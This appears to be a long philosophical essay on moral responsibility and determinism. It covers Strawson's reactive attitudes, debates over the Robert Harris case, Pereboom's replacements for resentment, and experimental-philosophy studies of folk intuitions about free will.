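Frankfurt, Watson, Fischer and Ravizza all ask what a person must be like to deserve blame. P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture he had given the year before, began instead with what people feel when others treat them well or badly. (He was the father of Galen Strawson, who later devised the Basic Argument.)

Strawson was responding to two groups. The "optimists" were compatibilists who justified blame and punishment by their good effects on behaviour. The "pessimists" objected that this ignores whether people deserve blame or punishment, and concluded that people can deserve them only if their choices are undetermined. Strawson agreed that the optimists had left something out, but he thought ordinary human feelings could supply it, without any theory about the causes of choices.

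### Resentment and the reasons for suspending it

If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he was trying to help you or acting out of contempt, but you will resent it much more if it was contempt. Strawson called resentment a reactive attitude, meaning a response to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show. Other reactive attitudes include gratitude, guilt, which people direct at themselves, and indignation, which is like resentment on someone else's behalf. These attitudes express a demand that people show each other reasonable regard. On Strawson's view, holding someone responsible means making this demand of them and being prone to resentment or indignation when they ignore it.

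People suspend these feelings for two kinds of reason. The first is that the act expressed no ill will. If Ruth took the money because she thought it was her wages, or because a robber forced her to, her employer should stop resenting her for it. He can still treat her as someone he might resent for something else.

Other pleas, such as "He's only a child" or "She has lost touch with reality", concern the person rather than the act. These lead us to stop making the usual demand and to take what Strawson called the *objective attitude*, seeing the person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson thought that you can fight someone you see this way, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

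We can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of being involved with them. So Strawson asks whether believing in determinism could, or should, lead us to see everyone like this all the time. His answer combines three claims, which *Practical Compatibilism and Ultimacy Pessimism* also separates:

- Determinism would not give us either of the ordinary reasons for suspending the reactive attitudes.
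- We could not give these attitudes up, whatever a theory told us.
- Even if we could, the truth of determinism would not make it rational to do so.

### Whether determinism gives a reason to suspend blame

People can show ill will even if determinism is true. They can know exactly what harm they are doing and not care. Strawson remarks that if every injury were innocent, the explanation would be universal goodwill, not determinism.

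Strawson is less convincing about pleas that concern the person. He says that no consistent theory could imply that everyone is abnormal. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, replies that this confuses being abnormal with lacking a capacity. If a disease blinded everyone, blindness would be normal, but nobody could see. Likewise, determinism might mean that everyone lacks a capacity that responsibility requires. To exclude this, Strawson would have to say which capacities matter, and he says very little about them. Theories of reasons-responsiveness are one way to specify them.

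Strawson argues more convincingly that when we exempt toddlers or neurotics, it isn't because we think determinism is true of them in particular. Children become responsible gradually, but it would be absurd to think that their behaviour gradually stops being determined. A psychoanalyst may free a patient from a neurosis by making his behaviour intelligible in terms of conscious purposes, but nobody supposes that the cure makes the behaviour any less determined. Strawson seems right about this, but incompatibilists can agree. They can say that toddlers lack the control that responsibility requires, and that determinism would deprive adults of that control in a different way.

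### Whether people could stop resenting each other

Strawson found it "practically inconceivable" that a theoretical belief could end ordinary human relationships and the feelings that go with them. He compared our commitment to these feelings with our commitment to induction, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. Hume showed that we can't justify this habit without relying on it, yet nobody can give it up. McKenna and Russell's *Perspectives on P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"* quotes a later book in which Strawson describes our moral feelings as "naturally secured" against arguments that they are unwarranted. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody can stop relying on induction even briefly, while Strawson himself says that people can take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults for short periods.

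Russell also distinguishes between being prone to resentment and resenting someone on a particular occasion. People will probably always be prone to fear, but someone who learns that a snake is harmless can stop fearing it, or at least recognise the fear as a mistake. Russell imagines discovering that hidden controllers have manipulated everybody. We would still be prone to resentment, but we might conclude that no actual case of it was justified, which is all a sceptic needs to show.

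The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction, drawn by Shaun Nichols, between immediate reactions and reflective ones. Ruth's employer may be unable to avoid a flash of anger when he finds the till empty. A sceptic can accept this and ask only that he not treat his anger as a reason to hurt her a week later.

### Whether it would be rational to stop

Strawson held that we can justify or criticise particular cases of resentment, but not the whole framework of attitudes, which we are given as members of a human society. If we could choose whether to keep the framework, he thought, we should weigh what human life would gain and lose, and determinism would be irrelevant. He added that nobody had explained why it would be more rational to keep the reactive attitudes if determinism were false. This is a fair challenge to libertarians, but many sceptics also think that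 indeterminism wouldn't help.

McGeer (2014) describes Strawson's defence as partly consequentialist, because it appeals to the effects of our practices. This is awkward, since Strawson had criticised the optimists for giving effects as the reason for blame. He could reply that he mentions effects only when discussing whether to keep the whole framework, and that we resent Ruth because of her indifference. But if Ruth asks whether she deserves people's anger, saying that human life would be poorer without anger does not answer her question.

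A practice can also be unjust even if it is universal and inescapable. If people everywhere blamed the sick for their illnesses and could not help doing so, the blame would still be unfair, because the sick would have done nothing wrong. Russell argues similarly that if we could not stop feeling resentment even after judging it unjustified, that would be disturbing, but it would not justify the feeling.

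Strawson can reasonably reply that we can see it is unfair to blame the sick because we already accept that people who show no ill will don't deserve resentment. He allows plenty of criticism of this kind, which comes from within the framework. So a sceptic needs to show that the standards we already use to excuse people would excuse everyone if we applied them consistently.

### Whether ordinary excuses extend to everyone

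The sceptic's argument is simple:

1. We excuse people when, and because, they could not help what they did.
2. If determinism is true, nobody can help what they do.
3. So if determinism is true, consistency requires us to excuse everyone.

Prašević (2024) notes in *Causal Determinism and Moral Responsibility* that an argument of this kind would shift the burden of proof to compatibilists if it worked. Compatibilists who follow Lewis deny line 2, while Wallace denies line 1.

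Inability explains why we excuse a man who is pushed and treads on someone's hand. It explains less well why we excuse a man who goes home in a colleague's identical coat, since he could have left it but didn't know it was hers. Wallace's principle that blame requires a broken obligation covers both cases, because neither man chose to do anything wrong. In a review of Wallace's 1994 book, Fischer (1996) quotes Wallace's conclusion that the accepted excuses "all indicate the absence of a culpable choice". Ruth did make a culpable choice, and determinism does not imply that she didn't.

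Wallace's other principle exempts people who lack the general powers to understand and meet moral demands. He accepts that determinism might leave everyone else no opportunity to use these powers differently, but he denies that responsibility requires one.

Fischer doubts that this is enough. Suppose someone implants a new value in a man's brain, together with a brief reluctance to think about it, and as a result the man knowingly does something wrong. He has made a culpable choice and his general powers are intact, yet Fischer thinks he is not responsible. Wallace answers that implanting a motive is in itself no worse than the influence of television or friends. If the man has an excuse, it is because something temporarily disabled his self-control, or cut him off from it as hypnosis does. Fischer then asks why, if being cut off from one's powers is an excuse, it doesn't excuse everyone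 who acts without reflecting in a deterministic world, since they couldn't have used their powers at the time either.

Wallace could say that hypnosis interferes with the mind while ordinary causes do not, but he would then need to explain why interference matters if the resulting lack of opportunity does not. Fischer thinks responsibility depends on the history of an act. Even so, Wallace explains everyday excuses better than line 1 does. The sceptic needs a case in which someone knowingly chose to do wrong but still seems less blameworthy because of how he became the person he was.

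### Robert Harris

Gary Watson discusses such a case in a 1987 essay, *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*. In 1978 Robert Harris and his brother stole a car to use in a bank robbery in San Diego. They took it from two sixteen-year-old boys who were sitting in it eating hamburgers. Harris shot both boys dead and then ate what was left of their food. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), he had already served two and a half years in prison for beating a man to death. He had none of the excuses Wallace describes, since he knew what he was doing and nobody had forced him.

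The essay then describes Harris's childhood. He was born prematurely after his father kicked his pregnant mother. His father beat him, and his mother came to blame him for her troubles and pushed him away when he wanted affection. At fourteen he went to a federal youth prison, where, according to his sister, other inmates raped him several times. She remembered him as a sensitive little boy.

Most readers feel both pity and outrage. Russell describes people going back and forth between seeing Harris as a victim and as a victimiser. These reactions need not be inconsistent, because you can be sorry about what someone suffered and still blame him for what he did. In the same way, you can admire a soldier's courage and blame him for looting.

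But the story of Harris's childhood also helps explain why he became so cruel. Watson points out that, if determinism is true, anyone with the same constitution and experiences would have become just as bad. The difference between Harris and the people who condemn him then seems to be a matter of moral luck. Watson concludes, against Strawson, that determinism seems relevant to the reactive attitudes.

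Most abused children do not become murderers, so abuse alone did not determine what Harris would do. But whatever made the difference, such as his temperament or the lack of a kind teacher, may not have been up to him either.

*Moral Responsibility and Evil* describes a paradox about extreme crimes. The worse an act is, the more we want to blame the person who did it, but the more we doubt that anyone sane and responsible could have done it. The paradox is particularly troublesome if resentment is a way of addressing someone, as Watson suggests, because it makes little sense to address a moral demand to someone who cannot understand it. If Harris had become completely unable to understand such demands, the callousness that makes people want to blame him would also exempt him from blame.

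The article's solution uses another of Watson's distinctions. An act is *attributable* to a person if it reflects who he is, and he is *answerable* for it if others can call him to account. The murders may reflect what Harris was like even if nobody could call him to account for them. This explains how we can call him evil and still doubt whether he was responsible, but it doesn't settle whether he deserved to suffer.

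The case of Harris, whom California executed in April 1992, does not prove that blame is incoherent. "He killed them knowingly" and "he did not choose the upbringing that made him cruel" can both be true. People contradict themselves only if they believe both that Harris deserved to suffer for the murders and that nobody deserves to suffer for what such a childhood produced. Readers may easily accept the first belief while reading about the boys he killed and the second while reading about the beatings he suffered. Someone who notices the conflict could stop blaming Harris or decide that a terrible childhood is no excuse. The Los Angeles Times describes many people as taking the harsher view, that criminals who lack compassion forfeit the compassion of others.

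### Living without resentment

Watson, who did not become a sceptic, considered whether people could give up retributive feelings and still make moral demands of one another. Derk Pereboom thinks they could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that resentment and indignation often harm relationships and provoke "destructive resistance instead of reconciliation". He would replace them with moral concern, disappointment, sorrow and resolve, through which people can communicate the same things to a wrongdoer without implying that she deserves to suffer. Someone who has done wrong can feel deep sorrow instead of guilt and be just as determined to change. Much of gratitude would also survive, since we can be thankful to a small child without thinking that she deserves praise in the basic sense.

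In a 2021 book Pereboom gives a central place to moral protest. Ruth's employer can tell her that she wronged him, ask her to explain herself and demand his money back without wishing her pain. Strawson had defined forgiving as accepting that the wrongdoer has repudiated what she did and giving up one's resentment. Pereboom suggests that forgiving means giving up one's protest.

Protest matters to Pereboom's case because the other substitutes may not be enough. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* classes disappointment as an objective attitude, along with frustration and relief. People can be disappointed by the weather, so an employer who felt only disappointment might no longer be treating Ruth as someone to reason with. But protesting to the weather would be pointless. By protesting to Ruth, he treats her as someone who can understand that she has done wrong and answer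 for it.

Defenders of Strawson doubt that close relationships could work like this. Seth Shabo argues that people who love each other take each other's ill will personally, which makes them liable to resentment. If a woman feels only sorrow when her husband betrays her, she may seem not to have been very close to him. Love may require being liable to resentment, but Russell's distinction implies that she could resent her husband and still decide on reflection that he did not deserve it.

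Strawson argued that we should judge the reactive attitudes by what human life would gain and lose without them. If he is right, and if resentment does more harm than the sorrow and protest Pereboom proposes instead would, we have reason to resent each other less even if determinism is false.

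## Why the same people judge that determinism does and does not excuse

Experimental philosophers, who study people's intuitions by asking about them, have found that stories much shorter than Robert Harris's can also lead people to conflicting judgments. Determinism is true in all of these stories, called vignettes, and the philosophers ask whether the people in them are free or responsible. Most people say yes for some vignettes and no for others.

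### A robbery, a fire and an abstract question

In 2005 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked students who had never studied free will to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a certain bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. In a pilot study, some students had objected that the story was impossible because Jeremy must have free will. So the researchers first asked whether the story was possible (most students thought not) and then told students to suppose that such a computer existed anyway. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a survey of this research by Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), reports that 83 per cent judged Jeremy blameworthy. In a version where he saves a child instead, 88 per cent judged him praiseworthy.

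This story emphasises prediction, and people may think that even an undetermined act could be predictable. Nahmias and colleagues therefore also described a world in which genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. In this world, the selfish Jerksons adopt Fred, who comes to think it is fine to get money however you can, and the kindly Kindersons adopt his identical twin, Barney, who comes to value honesty. Sixty per cent of participants said Fred deserved blame when he did something wrong, and 64 per cent said Barney deserved praise when he did something right.

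Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got the opposite answer by not describing a particular wrongdoer. They told students at the University of Utah about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including one man's decision to have French fries for lunch. Universe B is the same except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the students thought that our universe is more like B. The researchers then asked some of them whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no.

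Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and wants to be with his secretary. He sets up a device that burns down his house, knowing that his wife and three children will not be able to escape. Seventy-two per cent of these students said that Bill is fully morally responsible. They might have lost track of determinism by the end of the story, so Nichols and Knobe also tried a one-sentence version in which Bill stabs his family to death. Half the students who read this version thought he could be fully responsible, still far more than the 14 per cent who had thought this possible for people in general.

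Different students answered the abstract and concrete questions, so nobody in this experiment contradicted themselves. But each student got one of the two questions at random, so many of those who blamed Bill would probably have said no to the abstract question.

The early groups were also small, with 21 people for the robbery and 19 for the abstract question, according to *Do People Understand Determinism?* by Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer. When they gave the same descriptions to larger groups online, 86 per cent of those who read about Jeremy agreed that he was responsible, much as before. But 51 per cent of those who read about Universe A agreed that people there could be responsible, compared with 14 per cent in the original study. They had not set out to repeat that study, and their question left out the word "fully". Still, the result suggests that the original study, in which 86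 per cent gave the incompatibilist answer, exaggerates how many people are incompatibilists. The evidence for the gap between abstract and concrete questions is stronger, since a 2014 meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and Florian Cova, which pooled the results of many studies, found the gap to be robust.

The gap does not seem peculiar to Americans either. In 2010 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked people in four places the abstract question. The share who denied that anyone in Universe A could be fully responsible was 75 per cent in the United States, 72 per cent in India, 68 per cent in Colombia and 63 per cent in Hong Kong. In 2019 Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues gave 5,268 people in 20 countries concrete stories much like Bill's. Most answers were compatibilist about blame and punishment, but participants divided about equally on whether the person in the story had free will. Many people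 seem to find it easier to say that a determined wrongdoer is responsible than that he has free will. This is awkward for anyone who defines free will as the control that responsibility requires.

### Emotion

Nichols and Knobe suggested that most people hold an incompatibilist theory and apply it when they answer an abstract question. A vivid crime, they proposed, provokes an emotional reaction that overrides the theory. Emotion can affect blame. In an experiment by Lerner and colleagues, people who had just watched a film of a bully beating a teenager held careless people in unrelated stories more responsible than people who had watched abstract shapes did.

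To test their suggestion, Nichols and Knobe compared two concrete crimes, one more upsetting than the other. Bill stalks and rapes a stranger, and Mark cheats on his taxes. Each man has done the same thing many times before. Each student read about one of the men in one of the two universes. The table gives the percentage who thought he could be fully morally responsible, as Inarimori and colleagues report it.

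| | Rape | Tax evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Universe A (determined) | 64% | 23% |
| Universe B (decisions not determined) | 95% | 89% |

Nichols and Knobe considered two interpretations. Emotion may distort people's judgment, in which case their answers about the tax cheat show what they really think. Or emotion may be how people normally recognise responsibility, as P. F. Strawson's account of the reactive attitudes would suggest, in which case judgments made without it are less reliable. Nichols and Knobe preferred the first interpretation because students readily blamed the tax cheat in Universe B, and it would be odd if they could judge him properly there but not in Universe A.

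Outrage might also explain an extreme result that Knobe describes in *Free Will and the Scientific Vision*. Participants read that a neurological disorder had completely caused a man to commit several rapes, and that it would have made anyone else who had it do the same. They still tended to hold him responsible, although most compatibilists would want to know whether he could still respond to reasons.

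But emotion can't be the main reason for the gap between abstract and concrete questions. In 2012 Cova and colleagues tested patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia that blunts emotional reactions. If strong feelings produced compatibilist answers, these patients should have given fewer of them, but they too held determined wrongdoers responsible in concrete stories. Feltz and Cova's meta-analysis of 30 published and unpublished studies found that how upsetting the story was made only a small difference. According to Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Nahmias's group also found about as many compatibilist answers when the person in the story went jogging, which is unlikely to provoke strong feelings.

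Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found a similar gap in responses to a well-known sceptical argument. According to this argument, nobody knows anything, because every belief needs a justification and every justification needs another, without end. People generally accepted the argument when he put it abstractly and rejected it when he applied it to a concrete case. The gap may therefore have more to do with abstract questions in general than with crime or determinism.

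### Fate

Feltz and Melissa Millan tried another way of explaining away the compatibilist answers. In one of their stories, John decides to kill his wife so that he can marry his lover. God has known about this for lifetimes, and God's knowledge makes it impossible for John not to kill her. On average, people still attributed free will and responsibility to John, and those who did also tended to attribute them to people in deterministic stories. Feltz and Millan concluded that many people will call someone free no matter what. Such people would not really be compatibilists, because compatibilists require a person's own mind to play a part in what he does.

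However, John's mind does play a part in this story. God knows in advance that John will *decide* to kill his wife, and readers can assume that he kills her because of that decision. James Andow and Cova found that people who called someone like John free often thought that his mental states had affected what he did. When people were told outright that his mental states had no effect, most no longer attributed free will or responsibility to him. So whether people attribute freedom depends on whether a person's mind makes a difference to what happens, as compatibilists think it should.

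### Bypassing

Nahmias and Dylan Murray use the same idea to explain the *incompatibilist* answers. If determinism is true, earlier events may have caused Ruth to want the money, but she still took it because she wanted it. Nahmias and Murray suspect that many people overlook this and imagine Universe A as a place where people's beliefs, wishes and decisions have no effect on what they do. This misreading of determinism is called bypassing. Compatibilists agree that nobody would be responsible in a universe like that.

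In 2010 Nahmias and Murray had about 250 people each read one of four deterministic scenarios, two abstract and two concrete. Participants then rated their agreement with three statements about responsibility, free will and blame, and four about bypassing. Three of the bypassing statements were that people's decisions, wants and beliefs have no effect on what they end up doing, and the fourth was that people have no control over what they do. The more participants agreed with these four statements, the less responsibility and freedom they attributed to people (a correlation of −0.73). Participants also agreed with the bypassing statements much more after reading an abstract scenario, which could explain why abstract questions get incompatibilist answers.

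Someone who understands determinism may agree with the fourth statement, that people in Universe A have no control over what they do, because this is what incompatibilists believe. Counting agreement as a sign of confusion therefore makes the correlation stronger than it should be.

Rose and Nichols raise a more general difficulty in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, which is that a correlation doesn't show which judgment causes the other. Murray and Nahmias had used mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether one variable acts through another, but the method assumes a direction of causation and can't establish it. The reverse assumption also fitted the data. People might first decide that nobody in Universe A is responsible and then infer that the wishes of people there don't matter. Rose and Nichols asked 60 people about Universe A or Universe B and used a computer search to find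 the causal model that best fitted their answers. In that model, denying responsibility leads people to judge that bypassing occurs.

They also ask why people make this mistake about human actions but not about other things. Knobe had asked people to imagine computers in a deterministic universe, and they tended to reject the claim that the computers' programs and data would have no effect on what the computers did. They also tended to reject the claim that emotions would have no effect on facial expressions. In another study, people said that whether a volcano erupts would still depend on the physical processes before it. Yet many say that a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and wishes. If people were confused about determinism in general, they should make the same mistake about computers and volcanoes.

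Rose and Nichols suggest that people think of decisions as undetermined by nature, so a determined process cannot be a decision, just as a married man cannot be a bachelor. In later experiments, many participants denied that people in a deterministic universe make decisions at all, although most accepted that people there add numbers. Participants who think nobody there makes decisions can reasonably say that decisions have no effect there.

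Knobe proposes a broader explanation, which is that people picture the mind as a royal court, where beliefs and desires are advisers and the self is a monarch who listens to them and then freely chooses. On this view, a computer has no monarch, so it works normally under determinism, but a person would be left with advisers and nobody to take their advice. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* replies that ordinary talk about reflecting, weighing reasons and controlling oneself also fits a natural, compatibilist picture of the mind. The reply is right about ordinary talk, but it doesn't explain why people treat computers and human beings so differently.

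Dylan Murray and Nahmias found further evidence for their account when they rewrote the abstract descriptions to make clear that determinism does not imply bypassing. Participants agreed less with the bypassing statements and attributed more responsibility and free will. This is hard to explain if bypassing judgments are only a result of denying responsibility. But bypassing probably isn't the whole explanation. In a similar experiment, Gunnar Björnsson found that whether a story was abstract or concrete still affected judgments of responsibility after he accounted for bypassing. Cova answers that questionnaires measure bypassing imperfectly, and his simulations show that measurement errors could make a complete explanation look like a partial one.

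### Intrusion

People can also make the opposite mistake, called intrusion, by assuming that events in a deterministic story could still have gone differently. Intrusion casts doubt on the compatibilist answers. It would not be surprising, because people ordinarily think that human choices are open. In a 2004 study, Nichols asked children and adults to imagine that everything in the world was the same right up until something happened. Both groups were more likely to say that a pot of water then had to boil than that a girl had to steal a candy bar.

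In 2020 Thomas Nadelhoffer, David Rose and colleagues asked people who had read about the supercomputer to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely Jeremy was to do something other than what it predicted. The only correct answer is 0. Of those who read a concrete story, 79 per cent gave compatibilist answers about free will, but only 27 per cent did so and also answered 0. So about two thirds of the apparent compatibilists may have thought Jeremy might not do what was predicted. The test is strict, since an answer of 2, given because no machine is perfect, counts as a misunderstanding just as much as an answer of 90.

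Nadelhoffer and Samuel Murray (a different Murray) reported a more detailed test in 2023. People who had read about Universe A rated four statements about John and his French fries, and 67 per cent agreed with at least one. Agreement was strongly correlated with compatibilist answers (0.70). One statement was that people could have decided differently even if everything leading up to the decision had been exactly the same, which plainly contradicts the story. But another was that John could have decided not to have fries even though his decision was completely caused. A compatibilist who follows David Lewis believes that, so 67 per cent is probably too high an estimate of how many people misunderstood the story.

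Intrusion also doesn't explain why people answer abstract and concrete questions differently. Nadelhoffer and Rose's group found that intrusion was more common in abstract stories about people than in concrete ones. If intrusion were the main source of compatibilist answers, abstract questions should get more of them than concrete questions, but they get fewer.

Many people make both errors. Murray and colleagues gave 556 people one of seven standard vignettes and asked them to rate two statements for each kind of error. Sixty-nine per cent made the bypassing error, 55 per cent made the intrusion error, and 82 per cent treated the act as fated, agreeing, for example, that Jeremy would rob the bank no matter what. Fewer than 3 per cent made none of these errors. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, grouped by whether people made the bypassing and intrusion errors.

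| Errors | Free will | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bypassing nor intrusion | 4.16 | 5.39 |
| Bypassing only | 2.69 | 3.61 |
| Intrusion only | 5.26 | 5.64 |
| Both | 5.31 | 5.38 |

People who thought that Jeremy could still have done something else gave his freedom and responsibility similarly high ratings whether or not they also made the bypassing error, so the errors do not cancel out.

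The first row looks like the best evidence of what people think when they understand determinism. The about 70 people in it were compatibilists about responsibility and undecided about free will. But one of the bypassing statements was that it is not up to Jeremy whether he robs the bank, which is very similar to the conclusion of the Consequence Argument. Excluding everyone who agrees with that statement removes incompatibilists from the sample. One of the intrusion statements was that it was open to Jeremy to choose not to rob the bank, and excluding everyone who agrees with that removes some compatibilists. Murray and colleagues reply that people who agreed with the bypassing statements also tended to agree that Jeremy's wants and beliefs had no effect. This defence is reasonable, but Rose and Nichols would expect the same correlation among people who were already incompatibilists.

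### What seems to explain the act

Björnsson and Persson explain the conflicting judgments without claiming that anyone is mistaken. They propose that we hold a person responsible for something when we see a relevant part of her motivation, such as a desire or a value, as a significant part of its normal explanation. This fits familiar excuses. When Ruth steals out of greed, her greed explains the theft. But if a robber forces her to open the till, the threat explains her action better than anything about her desires and values.

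The description of Universe A mentions a chain of causes going back to the beginning of the universe and says almost nothing about motives. Readers therefore explain what people there do by earlier causes, and don't hold anyone responsible. In the story about the fire, Bill's wish to be with his secretary is the obvious explanation, so readers blame him. Neither answer requires a misunderstanding, because readers can explain an act by its distant causes without denying that motives also played a part. The proposal also allows another reading of Dylan Murray and Nahmias's rewritten descriptions, which is that telling people that wishes still matter in Universe A may bring motives back into the explanation, even for readers who never thought motives were bypassed.

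The theory has more difficulty explaining why people judge the rapist and the tax cheat differently. Both men have obvious motives, so it is unclear why determinism should make the tax cheat's motive so much less significant. Perhaps serious crimes draw more attention to motives, but then the theory still needs something like emotion to explain the difference.

What counts as a significant explanation also depends on who is asking and why. Ruth's employer, wondering why the till is empty, will think of her greed. A criminologist who wants to know why some people become thieves may think of her upbringing. Björnsson and Persson may have explained why blame seems right from one point of view and not from the other, but their explanation doesn't tell us which we should take when deciding whether Ruth deserves blame.

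### Two intuitions or no concept

Most of these explanations treat one of the two answers as what people really think and look for something that interferes with it. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues that each person typically finds both answers intuitive. When a questionnaire makes someone choose, she picks one but still finds the other intuitive. On this view, the percentages show how people settle the conflict but are little evidence of what they find intuitive.

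Knobe's most direct evidence about free will comes from a study by Oisín Deery and colleagues, who had people rate compatibilist and incompatibilist statements separately. One compatibilist statement was that deciding on the basis of my own values is enough to make me the ultimate source of my decisions. An incompatibilist statement was that I must also have had the final say about what my values were. Knobe reanalysed the data and found that most people agreed with both kinds of statement, and that people who agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other.

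These statements don't mention determinism, so people who misunderstand determinism can still answer them sensibly. But for the same reason, the study shows a conflict about sourcehood, the issue behind Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, and not directly about determinism. The same pattern may also arise because some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

Knobe also points out that answers to Hannikainen's question about free will split in much the same way in every region of the world. This is easy to explain if everybody shares the same two intuitions. Otherwise, each region must happen to contain about the same mix of people with different intuitions. But Stich and Machery argue that many philosophical intuitions differ between demographic groups, and Feltz and Edward Cokely have repeatedly found that extroverts give more compatibilist answers. Knobe can reply that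 such groups may share both intuitions but settle the conflict differently. He says this about people who do well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, who are more likely to give incompatibilist answers. The reply is plausible for them because the test is meant to measure how people deal with competing responses, but it is less obviously plausible for extroverts.

Samuel Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer draw a more radical conclusion. They argue roughly as follows:

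1. People's answers to these stories show what they think about determinism only if they are responding to determinism.
2. They can respond to determinism only if they have the concept.
3. Anyone who has the concept can draw the most important inferences from it.
4. Most people can't draw these inferences.
5. So their answers do not show what they think about determinism.

The high rate of errors is evidence for line 4. In addition, 36 per cent of the 556 participants agreed with both the bypassing and the intrusion statements. They thought both that it was not up to Jeremy whether he robbed the bank and that he could have chosen not to. Murray and colleagues think that people who give both answers probably lack a coherent idea of determinism rather than holding an unusual theory of it.

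Line 3 is the easiest to doubt. Philosophers often point out that someone can have the concept of arthritis and wrongly believe that she has it in her stomach. Murray and colleagues reply that such a person belongs to a community that uses the word correctly, whereas determinism hardly ever comes up in everyday conversation. But the vignettes explain the idea in a paragraph rather than relying on the word "determinism", and someone could understand that paragraph and still reason badly about what follows from it. Even philosophers who have studied determinism for decades disagree about whether it would leave anything up to us. Murray and colleagues have shown that people do not reliably stick to the stories as written, but not that they lack the concept.

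Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argues that researchers should take the strange answers at face value. If some people in a survey about abortion said that the souls of aborted fetuses go straight to hell, researchers might think those people badly mistaken, but shouldn't rewrite the questions until people stopped saying it. He thinks the answers about determinism likewise reveal an extreme form of incompatibilism. For example, people think that someone in a deterministic universe could give in to a craving for ice cream and buy some, but not that she could resist it.

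In a discussion below the article, Murray answers that his participants' statements contradict one another, as if someone said that abortion violates a fetus's right to life but doesn't kill anything. Knobe replies that he would expect contradictions from people with conflicting intuitions. Murray then suggests two ways to read the whole literature: either people have conflicting intuitions about determinism and agency, or they have no concept of determinism unless they have studied philosophy. Both predict inconsistent answers, and neither Murray nor Knobe says in the exchange what evidence would decide between the two readings.

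If Knobe is right, philosophers who feel torn about the five claims share their starting point with nearly everyone, and it doesn't matter much which answer most people choose after a few seconds' thought. If Murray is right, neither side can claim that ordinary people agree with it about determinism, though both can still appeal to judgments about familiar cases such as threats and compulsion.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

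The finding about computers supports Knobe less than it seems to. One might expect people with no concept of determinism to get confused about computers in Universe A as well as about human beings. But everyone already believes that a computer's output depends on its code, so even a participant who had ignored the whole story would give the right answer.

A coin would be a better test, because people ordinarily think that it could land either way. Researchers could ask whether a coin in Universe A might have landed differently if everything before it, including the throw, had been the same. If people say no about the coin but yes about a person's choice, they have understood the story but refuse to apply it to human beings, which would support Knobe. If they say yes about both, they have probably not understood the story, and Murray's reading becomes more likely.

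Knobe and Hannikainen have studied whether people feel the conflict. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, gives the abstract of a presentation on two studies, which covered fifteen thought experiments. In one study, participants reported whether they felt drawn to the answer they had rejected. The other recorded their mouse movements, which can show whether someone leans towards one answer before choosing another. Both found evidence of conflicting intuitions. The more popular an answer was, the more it attracted people who had rejected it.

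This suggests that people in a minority often feel drawn to the majority's answer, as we would expect if they share the majority's intuition. But they may partly be guessing what other people would say, and they may also waver with the mouse because they are unsure what the question means. The overall pattern also doesn't show how strong the conflict is in any one thought experiment. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to use the same methods with deterministic stories, and compare people who understand those stories with people who don't.

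One such comparison would be between philosophers and everyone else. Bauer (2026) announced in *Survey* that Hannikainen and Knobe had begun inviting philosophers in July 2026 to take a short survey about thought experiments. If philosophers who know exactly what determinism means still feel drawn to both answers, the conflict can't be due only to people lacking the concept. However, people who find free will puzzling may be more likely to become philosophers.

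Training ordinary people would avoid that problem. In a 2013 study, Deery and colleagues used examples to teach participants what it means for earlier events to completely cause later ones. Only those who then answered true-or-false questions correctly were asked about responsibility. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group to this kind of training and then measure how torn everyone feels. If Murray is right, the trained participants should contradict themselves much less often, and they may settle on one answer. If Knobe is right, they should feel just as torn as before. The test would have to leave out statements such as "it is not up to Jeremy whether he robs the bank", because philosophers who understand determinism disagree about those too.

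## How the wish to blame and belief in free will affect each other

Knobe and Murray disagree about how well people understand determinism, but what people want to be true may also affect their answers. Ruth's employer, angry about the empty till, has a motive to believe that she acted freely, since otherwise his anger might be unjustified. Conversely, if he came to doubt that anyone has free will, he might want to punish her less, and he might become less careful about his own honesty.

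### From blame to belief

In *Free to punish* (2014), Clark, Luguri and colleagues argued that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. The blogger Daniel Miessler summarises their five studies. People reported more belief in free will after considering an immoral act than a neutral one, and a stronger wish to punish explained the difference. Belief was also higher when the researchers staged a situation in which a cheater had not been caught. Hearing about real wrongdoing made people more dismissive of scepticism about free will. Belief was also stronger in countries with more crime, though such countries differ from others in many other ways.

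These results combine two claims. The first is that people think a wrongdoer, such as a thief, acted more freely than someone who did nothing wrong. The second is that wrongdoing strengthens people's belief that human beings in general have free will. Monroe and Ysidron (2019) tried to replicate the findings in three experiments and found no consistent evidence for the second claim. They did confirm that people attribute more free will to someone who behaves immorally, so a database of replications, FORRT's *Free to punish*, lists the outcome as mixed.

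Monroe and Ysidron also proposed, as an alternative, that any departure from a norm makes an act look free, whether the act is good, bad or just strange. When Ruth gives a customer the right change, she may only be doing what cashiers do. If she pockets the money or bursts into song, she is evidently doing more than following custom. On this explanation, people can see her act as free without wanting to blame her.

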